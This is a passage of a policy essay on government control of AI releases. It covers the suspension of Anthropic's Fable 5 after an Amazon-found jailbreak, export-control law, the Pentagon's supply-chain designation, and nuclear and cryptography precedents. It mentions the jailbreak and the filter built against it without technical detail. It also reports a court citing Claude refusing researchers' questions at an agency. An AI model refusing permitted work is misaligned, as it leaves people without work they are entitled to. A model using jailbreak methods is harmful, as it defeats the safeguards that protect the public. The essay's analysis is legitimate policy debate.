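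Amazon's report seems to be weak evidence that Fable was more dangerous than models already on sale, but officials couldn't be sure of that on the Friday evening. As the Center for AI Safety notes, Anthropic had judged the model too risky for the public without safeguards, so a real failure of those safeguards would have been serious. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Loveless, describes the case for stopping access first and settling the technical argument later. That could justify a suspension of a few days, but not one of nearly three weeks, because anyone with the report could have tried the prompts on older models in that time.

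On 26 June the government let a list of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupted more innocent programming work. The company made four promises:

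- to give officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards;
- to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work towards a common, voluntary safety standard for the industry.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". No statute required his approval for a model. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), it was unclear what Anthropic had done about access by foreigners, the order's stated subject. The known fix was a filter that also applied to Americans, which supports Swire's reading.

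### How far export control reaches

The Commerce Department controls exports of goods, software and technical information that have both civilian and military uses. A company may also need a licence to release controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, because this counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export".

Normally a company checks published lists to see whether it needs an export licence. But the Commerce Department can also send it an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and in private. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. It had never used one as broadly as it did in the Anthropic order. Commerce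 based the order partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but the order also covered civilians in other countries, such as a nurse in Manchester.

Two exclusions from export rules protect much scientific work. The rules don't normally apply to information or software that is available to the public without restrictions. This exclusion also covers a manuscript sent to a foreign journal for publication, so these rules would not have required Fouchier to get a licence for his flu paper. The other exclusion covers fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It lets a professor discuss unpublished results with a foreign student.

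Researchers lose the second exclusion if they accept secrecy for commercial or national security reasons. If the six had discovered the Kestrel method at a university and meant to publish it, they could explain it freely to foreign colleagues. Because their employer keeps it as a trade secret, the government could require a licence for the same conversation. Details that a custodian releases only to vetted applicants aren't public either. A rule that delays publication for safety can therefore allow the government to require a licence for sharing a finding.

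| What someone shares | Can export law restrict it? |
|---|---|
| A published paper | Normally not |
| An unpublished result of open research | Normally not, if the researchers mean to publish it |
| A company's secret method | Yes |
| Closed model weights | Very probably |
| Weights anyone may download | Normally not |
| Answers from a hosted model | Unsettled |

The Fable order depended on the last row. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the order was lawful, because a user who sends a question and reads the answer never sees the weights or the code. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and the department said in 2016 that potential access alone doesn't count. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

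Commerce could reply that users can copy a model by distillation. But people can also reconstruct source code from a compiled program, with a lot of effort, and the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the compiled program inside the country as a deemed export. The essay also suggests that Fable might count as published software because it was so widely available. That argument is weaker and hard to reconcile with the claim that users never received the software.

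Rozenshtein also considers the theory that individual answers are exports if they contain information needed to build controlled hacking tools. This would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if the filters didn't work, which was the point in dispute. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use, a sign that its members doubted existing law went that far.

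Legion, a small legal software company, sued over the order on 23 June, saying its survival was at stake. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left Legion little to sue over. Anyone who brings such a case is also at a disadvantage, because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies in court.

### Requests that companies accept

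The government also influenced releases without issuing orders. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to its restricted model, Mythos Preview. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials feared the model's hacking ability would reach the wrong people. They also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the government and more customers. This second concern had little to do with safety. Any customer might share it, but a private customer would not have had the same authority when asking Anthropic to turn others away.

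Anthropic could legally have ignored the request, but it already had a difficult relationship with the administration. In June it did admit more organisations.

Later that month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of customers at the government's request. In a memo quoted in Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Sam Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". He said OpenAI would have preferred a different arrangement and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. Altman could in theory have refused, but Fable was still offline, and he had just seen what the government could do to a company it disagreed with.

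On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a more regular process, asking developers to show the government new models 30 days before release. The process was voluntary and didn't define what would make a model unsafe. Anthropic says it had worked with US officials on testing Fable's safeguards for weeks before the launch. This early access didn't prevent the dispute, because the two sides had not agreed which failures would matter.

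### Limits on military use

Officials in these cases wanted a developer to restrict its model more, but earlier in the year the Pentagon had wanted Anthropic to restrict Claude less. Anthropic sold Claude to national security agencies under contracts that prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion. Anthropic refused.

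Kahn (2026) recounts in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon would remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and contractors could not use them in their work for the department.

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The narrower statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, while the other refers to "any person". On 27 August a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic under the narrower statute. The court found that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

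On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the broader statute by two votes to one. It found the Pentagon's concern reasonable because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would breach its terms. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the dissenting judge thought the law required hostile intent, but the majority did not. The majority also thought the Pentagon had acted because of the contract term, not Anthropic's opinions. It accepted that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law required before such a decision, but held that this had made no difference.

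Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely. Unless the ruling changes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts.

The Pentagon has a reasonable argument for buying elsewhere. Soldiers could die if software refused an instruction during an operation, and a company that sells ammunition doesn't expect to approve the targets. The same argument applies to a contractor that builds Claude into a weapon, but it is a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude to draft a progress report.

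The ruling could affect researchers more than the contract dispute does. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports the court's view that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company couldn't alter the model after delivery. If researchers train a model to refuse some request, the government can treat the refusal as a security risk. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials told the court no company could keep its safety promises if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" invited such treatment.

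Competition also weakened Anthropic's position. Google's April deal with the Pentagon allowed all lawful uses, which angered some Google employees. The Pentagon could therefore go to another supplier, as it had when Google left Project Maven.

### Nuclear physicists

In 1940, American physicists themselves decided to withhold their fission papers. By 1944 the US Army was running the bomb project and decided what scientists could tell the public and even one another.

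In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, signed a report to the Secretary of War. Their chairman was James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics. The Franck Report advised against using the bomb on Japan without warning and suggested first demonstrating it to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island. The scientists argued that a surprise attack would make an international agreement on nuclear weapons harder to reach. They also thought Soviet scientists could repeat the work within a few years, whatever America kept secret.

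A panel of four physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Fermi, advised the government that it had no acceptable alternative to using the bomb. The panel added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political and military questions. The United States bombed Hiroshima eight weeks after the Franck Report. Franck's group had no way to withhold the weapon, which belonged to the Army, and secrecy rules kept it from appealing to the public.

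Atomic scientists had more influence after the war. The Army supported a bill that would have given officers a large role in atomic research and set heavy penalties for security breaches. Scientists from the wartime laboratories formed associations, lobbied Congress and helped defeat the bill. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead put a civilian commission in charge.

The scientists did much worse on secrecy. The Act restricted all data on making atomic weapons, producing their fuel or using that fuel for power, until the commission chose to release it. A physicist's idea could therefore be secret from the moment she had it, even if she had never worked for the government. The most serious offences carried the death penalty. The commission also decided who could see secret work. In 1954 it took away Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing where his opposition to the hydrogen bomb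 counted against him.

A 1979 case tested this secrecy against the constitutional right to free speech. A federal judge temporarily barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author had no access to secret documents. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. The appeals court never decided whether the ban was constitutional, so the case mainly shows that a ban on publication stops working once someone else has the finding.

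If Congress passed an equivalent law for AI, the six researchers would need permission to discuss the Kestrel method with anyone outside a cleared group, including the people who repair software. Export control is narrower because it does not cover published papers.

### Cryptographers

Cryptographers had more bargaining power than the physicists because they could do important work outside government, on ordinary computers. In the 1970s researchers at Stanford and MIT found ways for strangers to exchange coded messages without first agreeing on a secret key. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In 1977 one of its employees warned an engineering society that publishing such work might break the arms export rules. The next year the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, but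 withdrew it after protests.

The NSA then sought a compromise. In 1981 a committee made up mostly of academics recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication. The NSA could explain its concerns and ask for changes, but authors would still decide whether to publish. Davida, who sat on the committee, dissented. Some researchers used the system, and the agency rarely objected to what they sent.

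Until the end of 1996, US law classed most encryption programs as munitions, so companies commonly made weaker versions for export, with keys only 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about a trillion, few enough for a group of computers to search. A 128-bit key has 2^88 times as many. In 1995 a French computer scientist used more than 100 machines to break a message from the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days.

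Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed an export licence, and he sued in 1995. Four years later a federal appeals court ruled for him in *Bernstein v. United States*. The judges held that source code deserves protection as speech because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another. They objected that the licensing system gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for decisions, and didn't let applicants ask a court to review a refusal.

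The court withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but before they did, the Clinton administration changed the rules. From January 2000, people could publish encryption source code online if they notified the government. Researchers won most of what they wanted, but they had help from software companies that were losing sales to foreign competitors, and strong encryption was already available abroad.

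All three of the judges' objections apply to the Fable order. It had no published standard for when a model is too dangerous, no end date and little prospect of court review. But Bernstein wanted to publish something people could read, so a paper about the Kestrel method would have the strongest claim to the same protection. Weights have a weaker claim because no person wrote them and nobody can read them as an explanation, although researchers do learn from studying them. The claim for access to a hosted model is weaker still, because the developer is selling a service. American free-speech law therefore protects researchers best when they publish findings, and probably gives them much less control over the systems they build.

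### Who ought to decide

The case for leaving the decision to researchers is that they usually understand a danger before anyone else. Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Fable, and outside experts quickly questioned how serious it was. Franck's committee was also right about the Soviet Union, which tested a bomb in 1949, partly with the help of spies. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, had thought the Soviets might need 20 years.

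But many of the decisions aren't technical. Suppose releasing Kestrel would prevent 100 small break-ins at hospitals each year and cause one that shut down a city's emergency rooms for a week. Researchers are the best people to estimate those numbers, but they have no better claim than a patient or a nurse to say whether the exchange is worth making. They may also disagree, as Franck's group and Oppenheimer's panel did. And many own shares in the company whose model they are judging.

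Companies have even less claim to decide for the public. Reddie points out that they have become gatekeepers for strategically important technology while facing commercial pressures that may conflict with the public interest. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. In its statement on the Fable order, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Government attention is also predictable when a company repeatedly warns that its model is dangerous.

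A government has a better claim to decide who may use a model because voters can remove it. But most of the people who lost access to Fable couldn't vote in American elections. Swire argues that the United States would suffer too if major European banks failed because they couldn't get the best tools for finding weaknesses. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, fears that such orders will drive foreign customers to Chinese models. The American government ought to take allied countries into account when it makes such decisions, preferably by consulting them.

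An elected government can also abuse a power that has no written limits. Hashim thinks it is good that the White House is acting at all, and he is right that waiting for Congress could be dangerous. But he complains that the White House has no defined standards for what makes a model safe to release. A developer that doesn't know the standard has to stay on good terms with officials, and whether a hospital can use a model should not depend on how well an executive gets along with them. During the Fable dispute, according to Hashim's newsletter, Anthropic sent its cofounder Tom Brown to White House meetings in place of Amodei, whom officials reportedly found "too difficult to talk to".

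Official discretion without written rules is particularly bad for researchers who want to speak out. Axios reports that the administration described the expert Anthropic had consulted as a "radical Democrat", which didn't address the technical point. If officials can delay a release for any reason, a developer has a new motive to keep its staff from criticising those officials. Researchers outside the company also have less evidence to work with, because administration officials reportedly told CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to stop publishing its evaluations of models.

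A written standard would help with much of this. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have proposed scoring a jailbreak on four things: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first, because a much smaller model could do the same. But companies shouldn't write the scale alone, since they would profit from a lenient one.

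A fairer process would separate estimating the danger from deciding what to do about it. A panel of researchers with no stake in the developer or its competitors could test the model and publish its estimate, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. An official who answers to elected representatives would then apply a threshold set by legislators, and would have to explain any departure from the panel's estimate. In an emergency, the official could act first, provided the panel reported within a few days. Under that rule, someone would have run Amazon's prompts on Haiku 4.5 in mid-June, and Commerce would have had to explain publicly why Fable was still switched off.
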